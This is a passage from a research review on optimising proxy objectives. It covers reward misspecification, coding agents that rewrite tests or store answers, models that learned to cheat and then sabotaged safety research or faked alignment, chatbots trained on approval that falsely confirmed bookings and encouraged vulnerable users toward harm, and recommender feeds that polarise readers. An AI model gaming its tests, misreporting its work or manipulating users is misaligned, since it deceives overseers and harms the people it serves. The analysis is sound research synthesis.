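The true reward fell in five of nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues invented the faults themselves, so these figures don't measure how often real objectives fail.

They raised the networks' capability in four ways. Mostly they made the networks larger, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also trained for longer in Riverraid, where the true reward rose at first and later fell. (The table counts that objective as harmless, so the table evidently reflects network size, not training time.) Giving the network finer control over the cars left the proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. Increasing COVID testing, which gave the network better information about the epidemic, lowered the true reward slightly.

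Some invented numbers help explain the traffic case, in which larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose twenty cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, the cars behind it have to brake one after another, and all 21 end up travelling at 18 metres per second. If it stops, the other twenty continue at 20 metres per second, and the average over all 21 is about 19. Stopping therefore gives a higher average speed, although the stopped car's passenger never arrives. Stopping a car isn't difficult, so the smaller networks presumably never discovered that doing so raised the average.

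The other falls are more debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill, but many public health officials would call it good policy. The larger diabetes networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the higher overall cost of treatment is a loss only for patients who put cost first.

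In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, but the true reward sometimes fell anyway. The exception was the most vivid example, the average-speed objective, which is the least surprising case because its correlation with the true reward was negative.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad networks by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. On at least one task, each of their detectors had less than a 60 per cent chance of ranking a bad network as more suspicious than a good one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

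### When influencing the assessment pays better

Apart from a few that exploited a bug in Riverraid, these networks exploited how the objective was defined and did not interfere with how it was measured. Wang and Huang model an agent that divides its effort among measured and unmeasured qualities, and ask when a more capable agent would start putting effort into influencing the assessment itself.

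In their model, designers give each quality a weight *w*, and the evaluation gives each measured quality a weight *r*. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for measured qualities
- (1 − λ)*w* for unmeasured ones

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. Wang and Huang prove the two results already described, that the agent neglects unmeasured qualities and that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools.

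They also propose a *distortion index*, which is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designers' weight. It should predict faults before release, such as flattery in a chatbot whose evaluation overrates user satisfaction. They state that, if effort is equally productive everywhere, a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, but this is not always true because the qualities compete for the same effort. Suppose designers value three qualities equally, their indices are 1.1, 10 and 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of effort. The quality with an index of 1.1 then gets about 1 per cent of the effort when it should get a third.

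The rest of their argument is conjecture. They suggest that an agent below some threshold of capability puts all its resources into the work, while one above it diverts some to making the evaluation less effective, for example by producing output that is harder to assess. This would be because each further hour of work adds less to the score than the one before, while the gain from influencing the assessment may grow with capability.

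For example, suppose an agent has *B* hours, and *e* hours of work add 20√*e* to both its score and the value to its user. The next hour of work then adds about 10/√*e* to each, while an hour spent influencing the assessment adds *B*/100 to the score and nothing for the user. An agent with up to 100 hours scores highest by spending them all on work. An agent with 200 hours scores highest by working for 25 and spending the other 175 on influencing the assessment. Doubling the agent's hours from 100 to 200 therefore halves the value to the user, from 200 to 100.

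Wang and Huang call such a range a *capability trap*. As in the Goldilocks theorem, a moderate agent serves people best, but in this version the agent's behaviour doesn't change abruptly. At 101 hours, the agent still works for about 98. A new behaviour can start at a threshold and increase gradually from there.

In arguing for a threshold, they assume that evaluation doesn't cover more as agents become more capable, which would be wrong if evaluators used better AI too. They also haven't shown that the net gain from influencing the assessment keeps rising with capability, so an agent could in principle cross the threshold and later cross back. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes a new kind of risk from models that can reason about how people evaluate them.

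### Cheating by coding agents

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on an AI system's training or test objective in a way its designers did not want. Coding agents are useful for studying it because their work often counts as finished once it passes automated tests, and a program can pass those tests without doing its job.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs with shortcuts available, such as skipping a required check or copying an answer from a file meant for the grader. Each job also had a harder version that required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of some of the models took a shortcut.

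| Model | Standard jobs | Harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models make the most useful comparison because they started from the same base model. Developers trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's higher rate of shortcuts (13.9 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for V3) fits the idea that optimising harder for a score encourages them, although the two training processes also differed in other ways. The results on harder jobs fit the idea that agents switch strategy when honest work takes more effort relative to a shortcut. A successful honest run typically needed 23 actions on those jobs, compared with 12 on the easier ones.

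Experiments that follow a single model through training provide more direct evidence. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that one small model exploited the tests in 3 per cent of cases before training and 38 per cent afterwards, measured on problems it had not trained on. Another did so in 3 per cent of cases after learning from examples and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs of two small models on programming problems with a known loophole, to predict the step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit it. Letting the model make more attempts at each problem could make it reach that step earlier, probably because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up and earn a reward. But a model that cheated more at the start did not always reach that step sooner. Deng and colleagues also found problem orders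 that delayed the step by 97 per cent on average, so cheating can become common much earlier or later even when the objective and the problems are the same.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives the clearest example of a change of strategy. It tracks two models that could rewrite their own tests. The models tried to do so for about ten training steps and failed, then spent about fifteen steps on honest solutions. When honest solutions stopped raising the reward, the models went back to rewriting the tests, using a different method that worked. Both models went through the same three phases in all five repeats.

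A search can make a similar switch without any training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests for features used together. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Partway through, the search had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It then chose a version that had stored the answers to the visible tests and passed 97 per cent of them, but none of the hidden ones.

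Across all tasks, longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and the worst gaps often grew. Most gaps came from features that worked separately but not together, rather than from stored answers. Such failures are closer to unfinished work than to a new strategy. Adding visible tests for combinations of features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

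More capable models are not consistently worse. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in models with higher general ability. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found no clear trend in cheating over time across developers, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They could not rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks, and Thaman's results make this a serious possibility. A short test could also easily miss the behaviour. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three capable models often needed several rounds of a word game to discover a shortcut, but almost always used it again afterwards.

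Evidence from the newest models is mixed. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model that the independent evaluator METR had tested. Estimates of how long a task it could handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. OpenAI then tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the released product, did so in 48 per cent of cases, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer can evidently make a model more capable while reducing one kind of cheating.

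Better evaluation can also reduce shortcuts. Thaman cut their average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by checking steps explicitly, protecting the grading and restricting access to files, and the models still completed almost as many tasks. But Anthropic writes that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that its audits before release did not reveal severe misalignment that was discovered later.

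### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests may do more harm if it also starts to misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported this in models that had learned to cheat in realistic coding environments. The models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share their developers' aims, although the objective did not reward any of these behaviours.

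Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with a different model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about some ways to cheat. They then placed it in simulated situations where it could, for instance, blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in the runs where it never learned to. This is good evidence that the cheating, rather than the training itself, led to the misconduct.

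The spread of misconduct also depends on how the model interprets what it is doing. When Jose and Stastny's training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but showed about as little other misconduct as models that had not learned to cheat. A model taught the same view beforehand, through some 56,000 invented documents, endorsed it when asked but misbehaved more after training than models that had never seen the documents. Another method, training a model to have a good character, did not stop it from learning to cheat in coding tasks, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026).

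The continuity argument holds only if harm depends solely on how much of the objective a system achieves. That assumption fails here, because models that learned to cheat on the same tests behaved very differently from one another elsewhere.

### Whether the thresholds are real

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops they observed *phase transitions*, after physical changes such as freezing. A well-known objection to claims of sudden change comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models only because of how researchers score them.

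Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and the marker accepts it only if every digit is right. As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. The improvement is steady if the marker counts correct digits, but looks like a sudden breakthrough if the marker accepts only perfect answers.

The objection clearly applies to the halfway mark that Deng and colleagues use, which is a convenient cut-off on a rate that can take any value. If one attempt in a thousand exploits a loophole at first and the odds double every ten steps, the rate is about 3 per cent after 50 steps, 51 per cent after 100 and 97 per cent after 150. The rate passes the halfway mark near step 100, but the odds grow at the same pace before and after it.

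Thaman reports that shortcuts rise sharply when jobs reach five linked steps, and argues that the rise is real because the fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself. That explanation is sensible, but the evidence is limited. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, which gives 65 chains at length five, so the average rate of 8.1 per cent at that length represents only about five chains with shortcuts.

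All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the falls that Pan and colleagues found, because average journey time already gives partial credit. But luck might explain some of their suddenness. Even if the probability of ending up with the bad strategy rises gradually with network size, a few training runs at each size could appear to show a sudden fall. Many repeats at each size would show whether that probability rises gradually.

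A change of strategy also differs from a jump in a score because we can observe it without choosing a scale. The car either joins the motorway or stays on the slip road. A smoother metric can remove a false threshold, but it can also hide a real change, as the score did in the table of skill levels at the start, where it was the smoothest measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, and nobody could tell the difference from its score as long as the coin stayed there.

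A better way to tell whether a switch has to be abrupt is to look at the strategies between the old one and the new one. If every mixture of two strategies scores worse than either alone, a strong optimiser will skip the mixtures. This may be true of the cars, since one that creeps down the slip road and joins slowly probably holds up more traffic than one that joins quickly or stops. It is less true of programs, which can store some answers and compute the rest. Gabor and colleagues saw a coding agent store answers to a few of the tests and then, often, attempt a genuine solution.

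A gradual change can amount to a change in kind. Pan and colleagues cite the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, which argues that large collections of particles behave in ways that are hard to predict from the laws governing each particle. An ammonia molecule flips between two mirror-image shapes billions of times a second. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly, and a sugar molecule effectively never flips. The same laws apply to all of them and there is no sharp break at any particular size, but sugar has a lasting left- or right-handedness that ammonia lacks.

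A strategy is new if weaker methods didn't use it, even if the change is gradual. By that standard, the model that went from 3 to 38 per cent in *Countdown-Code* may only have done more of what it already did. The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* are a better example, because the method that finally worked differed from the one they started with.

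## When the optimiser changes the people it measures

A coding agent that rewrites its tests changes the thing that measures its work. For a feed or a chatbot, people do the measuring. A feed optimised for clicks can get more of them by learning what its readers like, or by changing its readers so that they click more.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies cases where a system changes the mix of inputs it receives. This can happen without anybody changing their mind. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory stories may drive away its moderate readers, and its predictions then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict. Such changes are not always bad. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions false because drivers brake when they hear it.

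According to Wiblin and Harris's summary, *The Social Dilemma* claims that algorithms try to shift what people believe and enjoy so that it becomes easier to predict what will keep them on the site. That would take planning, but a feed optimised only for the next click could also change its readers through a feedback loop. A feed could also change what writers and video makers produce for its readers without changing the readers' tastes.

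The research below on planning and feedback loops uses simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would react. It can show what an optimiser would do if people reacted that way, but not whether real people do.

### Planning several steps ahead

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a program to recommend 30 political articles in a row to a simulated reader. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the program's reward depended on clicks. A strongly left-wing reader started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for any other. The researchers assumed, as some studies of social media users have found, that articles from the opposing side make readers keener on their own side. They capped the chance of a click at 75 per cent.

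A program that optimises only for immediate clicks would show this reader only left-wing articles, with an expected total of 12 clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that eight right-wing articles are enough to push the reader to the cap. Those eight would produce an expected 0.8 clicks, and the 22 left-wing articles that follow would produce 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing the right-wing articles first increases total clicks only if the program plans over enough articles. It would reduce the total in a session of 14 articles and slightly increase it in a session of 15.

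Kasirzadeh and Evans's program learned a strategy like this. It spent roughly the first quarter of a session finding out which side the reader was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, and in the second half mostly articles from the reader's own. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing readers, with the sides swapped, and on readers who had not appeared in its training. Centrists, whom it had no way to polarise, mostly got what they already liked.

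The researchers also define manipulation without reference to a program's intent. They imagine training the same program in a world where recommendations have no effect on anyone's preferences. If the real program would make a different recommendation from the imagined one in any situation, it is exploiting its influence over people.

Planning earned few extra clicks, however. A simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best so far, earned about as many. It probably polarised its readers slightly too, since some of its random choices came from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a milder one did about as well. If they are right, a developer could give up the harmful strategy and lose few clicks, but couldn't count on training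 to avoid it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied what harm a strategy like this does to the user. Their simulated users' tastes drifted in response to what the users expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead, and used three methods to value the content that users chose.

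| Tastes used to value the content | Short-sighted | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Planning raised engagement by 31 per cent, but the content became worthless by the standard of the users' original tastes. This is a reversal, provided those tastes are the right standard.

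A change in someone's tastes isn't obviously a harm. Someone whose friend drags them to the opera for a year may come to love it, and few people would call that a harm just because the person used to prefer football. Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender shouldn't keep people as they are, so they added the bottom row, a rough proxy for how tastes would develop without interference. The planning recommender does worse by that standard as well. A planning recommender trained to do well on all three measures scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Most of the damage was therefore avoidable, but avoiding it reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

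The researchers chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they point out that not every real setting does. They also write that nobody has yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice.

### Feedback without a plan

An obvious precaution is to reward a program only for the next click, so that it has no incentive to change people for later gain. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a repeated game. In each round, a program can give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. A program that maximises only its current score should never make this trade, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

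The researchers then added a second layer of optimisation, which trained a group of programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the programs often began to invest. Each one still learned only from the present round, but the outer layer favoured programs whose earlier investments were paying off. Performance was scored the same way as before, so this is close to a clean comparison, which historical cases seldom allow. Stronger optimisation of the same objective led to a strategy that the weaker method had almost never used.

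Even without the second layer, a standard learning method that was supposed to ignore the future ended up investing 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It tended to invest several times in a row, so it credited each investment with points that the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing users a topic increased their interest in it. The second layer made the predictions more accurate, and it made users' interests shift faster and further. When programs of equal accuracy were compared, the second layer increased the shift only in those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. It reduced the shift in weaker programs, so a developer who tested the method on one of those would have concluded that it was safe.

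A program that really is short-sighted can still change people. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start with a user who sees the same kind of item again and again. In their simplest model, the user's interest μ changes with each showing according to

μ(next) = (1 + k) × μ(now) + b

Suppose b is zero and interest starts at 1. If k is 0.1, interest reaches 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1, it falls to 0.35 after ten showings and keeps falling. The outcome depends on whether exposure strengthens or weakens an interest, which the recommender doesn't control. Someone who hears the same song every day will probably tire of it, while someone who reads about the same political scandal every day may not.

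Jiang and colleagues prove a more general result for interests that also vary at random. Suppose an interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and one below that level always has a chance of falling further. If the item keeps appearing, the interest will eventually pass any limit, though it may come straight back. To prove that it stays extreme, they have to assume that strong interests grow on average and strong dislikes deepen, which is close to assuming what they set out to prove.

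The recommender can affect how fast a user's interests drift. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders by simulating a user who saw five items from a pool of 100 in each of 5,000 rounds. Interests drifted slowest when items were chosen at random. They drifted faster with two methods that learned from clicks, and faster again with a recommender that had exact data on the user's current interests. They drifted fastest with one that had data on which items would change those interests most quickly. All but the random recommender soon narrowed their choices to about five items.

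On the whole, this supports the continuity argument. The user ends up at an extreme with every recommender, including the random one, and a better optimiser only gets the user there sooner. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the speed of the drift, because adding a little noise to the well-informed recommender sped it up, and only larger amounts slowed it down. When new items kept arriving at a steady rate, the drift stopped for the random recommender and for the two that learned from clicks. Real feeds get new posts all the time, though thousands of new posts about the same subject may affect a reader much like one post repeated.

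### Writers who adapt to the ranking

People who post to a feed also respond to it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. On TikTok, videos of under 15 seconds remained dominant after the company lifted its limit on length. The essay suggests that this may be because viewers are more likely to finish a short video, and finishing is a strong signal in the ranking.

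The rewards for adapting are large. On TikTok, an account's most popular video has on average 64 times as many views as its median video, and on YouTube it has 40 times as many. On both platforms, the top fifth of an account's videos get about three-quarters of its views. A feed that relies entirely on predictions scores each post separately, so a loyal following gives little protection to someone who refuses to adapt.

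This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and it doesn't require the feed to model anyone's psychology or plan. Newspaper editors learned long ago which front pages sold, and a feed speeds up the same process by giving millions of people a score for every post within hours.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a version of this process in which the writers were language models. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the writers on the winners. In one version of the training, the writers also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate model then checked the messages for harmful content. The table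 shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the version with prediction.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harm in social media posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
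| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Some of the false statements were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and another changed a bombing's reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

The results only partly support the title's suggestion that the models gained popularity at the expense of honesty. Llama's posts became more popular while its disinformation fell. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but beat the untrained model's in only 50.5 per cent of contests, so the false claims hardly helped it sell. El and Zou's summary pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. A check with real people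 confirmed that the training made at least Llama's sales pitches more persuasive. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The study is fairly weak evidence for a new kind of harm, because the untrained models already produced every kind of harmful content in the table. Most of the changes are modest increases, and even Qwen's disinformation, which nearly tripled, was present before training.

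### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can influence the people it measures more directly, because it talks to them one at a time. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. They started with a model that had already been trained by its developers to be safe, and it behaved well in nearly all the conversations.

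Within a few rounds of training, the model began encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model told the user that the booking had gone through. Users who were undecided about trying something harmful heard less about the risks, so more of them went ahead.

Only some of these behaviours change the user. Encouraging someone who already wants to take drugs serves a wish they already have, though a bad one. A false confirmation changes what the user believes. Talking an undecided person into something harmful changes what they do, and simulated users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues say this last set-up is unrealistic.

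In the experiments so far, all the users could be won over by harmful means. The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users respond this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to use the users' background descriptions to distinguish the two groups. It encouraged harm among the 2 per cent and behaved properly with everyone else. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible, but the result held without such hints.

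This chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The researchers also mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which improved those scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. For the booking conversations, they had another model remove bad examples from the training data. The chatbot then stopped inventing confirmations but began talking users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

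Reading real conversations would work better than a standard test, because standard questions don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. An auditor who read 100 conversations picked at random would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one with a vulnerable user, but would still have to recognise what was wrong with that conversation.

The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the 2 per cent is an assumption, not an estimate. They found that even this small a share was enough to produce the harmful behaviour. Planning played little part, since the behaviour appeared in conversations of one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten exchanges didn't make it significantly worse, perhaps because the training became unstable.

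The best-documented case with real users is less clear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The results of the company's behaviour tests were generally good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it focused too much on short-term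 feedback.

Users' approval suggested that the model had improved, but the company soon judged that it had become worse. The objective had changed along with the model, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a developer pursues the same objective harder, although it looks like a case where optimising a proxy harmed the intended goal. The safeguards failed before the release but worked within days of it. They probably worked so quickly because ChatGPT had a single default personality for some 500 million weekly users, who could all see the flattery. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

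### What individual tailoring adds

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that editors and advertisers have always shaped people's tastes. For example, a partisan newspaper that prints the other side's most annoying opinions does to its whole readership what Kasirzadeh and Evans's program did to one reader at a time. The sceptic can add that real feeds mostly rank posts by the immediate reaction each is predicted to get, which leaves little room for long campaigns to change anyone.

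The point about immediate reactions is a good answer to the film's claim about planning, but it may not stay true. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. The point also doesn't address feedback loops or writers who adapt, because neither requires planning. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that effects such as YouTube's supposed rabbit holes come from algorithms and users together, and that researchers are not close to explaining the loops between them.

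The comparison with editors fails for a different reason. Suppose good advice pleases half of all users, while bad advice pleases 90 per cent of a vulnerable group, who make up 2 per cent of users, and 10 per cent of everyone else.

| Who gets the bad advice | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 50.0% |
| Everybody | 11.6% |
| Only the vulnerable group | 50.8% |

An editor who must print the same page for everyone would lose most of the audience by printing the bad advice. Even an editor who cares only about approval will leave it out, so the presence of the other 98 per cent of readers protects the vulnerable ones. A system that can treat each person differently removes that protection. Giving the bad advice to the vulnerable people then raises its objective by less than one percentage point. This is one way a very small rise in the objective can come with a serious harm.

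In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, individual tailoring passes more than one of the tests for a new kind of harm. It harms people whom a uniform message would not have harmed, and checks of average behaviour don't detect it. It also makes the proxy work against the intended goal for the targeted users, whose ratings rise as the advice they get becomes worse. The wrong itself is old, as a defender of the continuity argument could point out, since swindlers have always picked out gullible victims. But a swindler has to find each victim and intend to cheat them, whereas in the simulation nobody chose the victims or intended the harm.

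The case is weaker for feeds. Jiang and colleagues' results are mostly about speed, and the reversal that Carroll and colleagues found depends on planning and on which tastes one counts. Much also depends on how much information a system has about the person who rates it. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained on the judgements of paid raters usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters generally share. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has even more information about them.

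## What experiments on social media feeds have found

Experiments on actual platforms can show how real people react to a more strongly optimised feed. Researchers have come closest to varying only the strength of the optimisation by comparing a feed ranked by predicted engagement with a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

These experiments compare a fully ranked feed with a chronological one, which doesn't optimise anything, so they reveal little about the effects of intermediate levels of optimisation. The chronological feed also draws on fewer posts, since a ranked feed usually adds some from strangers.

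### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, the study collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

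| Users' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve and we picked one tweet at random from each feed, the tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier in about 63 per cent of pairs, but the reader would prefer it in only about 52 per cent.

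The extra anger looks like more of an old harm, since editors have long known that outrage sells papers. The ratings of political tweets suggest a newer one. Twitter's tests had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, yet users wanted the political tweets it chose less than those they would have seen without ranking. For those tweets, the proxy seems to have worked against the intended goal, which is one of the criteria for a harm that is new in kind. Because we can compare only the ranked feed with an unranked one, we can't tell whether lighter ranking would have served users better or whether engagement was a bad guide to political tweets from the start.

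People's stated wishes are also a debatable standard. Milli and colleagues reordered each user's twenty or so tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see them. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A larger pool of tweets might have included more civil ones from the other side.

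The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment. The audit may also understate the ranking's full effect. It used chronological tweets as the baseline, but years of ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch on X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked 715 Americans how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their own, at 0.30 on average, but the values that the ranking pushed up had a correlation of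 −0.15 with the users' own. The ranking therefore made the fit worse on average, though this doesn't mean that people saw a feed full of things they rejected, because the posts being reordered suited them fairly well to begin with.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People usually like or repost things that agree with their values, but they often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post that one user in a hundred would reply to scores 0.27, while a post that one user in five would like scores 0.20. The proxy's errors would then be largest for some of the posts that users agree with least. In theory, this is the pattern of errors that can leave people worse off than no selection.

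The explanation fits the finding that the mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), since Democrats' replies went to posts that fitted their values less well. But the evidence on replies is limited, because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up less than 7 per cent of engagement. A replication found a similar mismatch for Democrats but a very slight positive fit for Republicans, so the mismatch may not hold for everyone.

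### Switching the ranking off

These audits measured posts and immediate reactions. To test whether ranking changes people's opinions, researchers have to change what people see for longer. In the largest such experiment, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. The sample, including those who kept the normal feed, was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to the public affairs school at Guess's university (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

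The change had a large effect on what people did and saw. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that people with the normal feed spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed 37 per cent more. Removing the ranking cut the time people spent by about a fifth. The table shows how the content of Facebook feeds changed.

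| Type of content | Share of Facebook feeds on average | Change with chronological order |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

Chronological order, however, had no significant effect on dislike of the other party, disagreement about issues or political knowledge. Because the sample was so large, this is good evidence that a few months without ranking does little to change the opinions of people who are used to it. Ranking does make people spend more time on the platform, but that increases an old kind of harm, if it is a harm at all.

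The finding about untrustworthy sources suggests that the optimised feed was the more reliable one, which is evidence against critics of ranking. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, many of them meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original article did not report these changes. In a separate set of Facebook data, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent in this period. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage.

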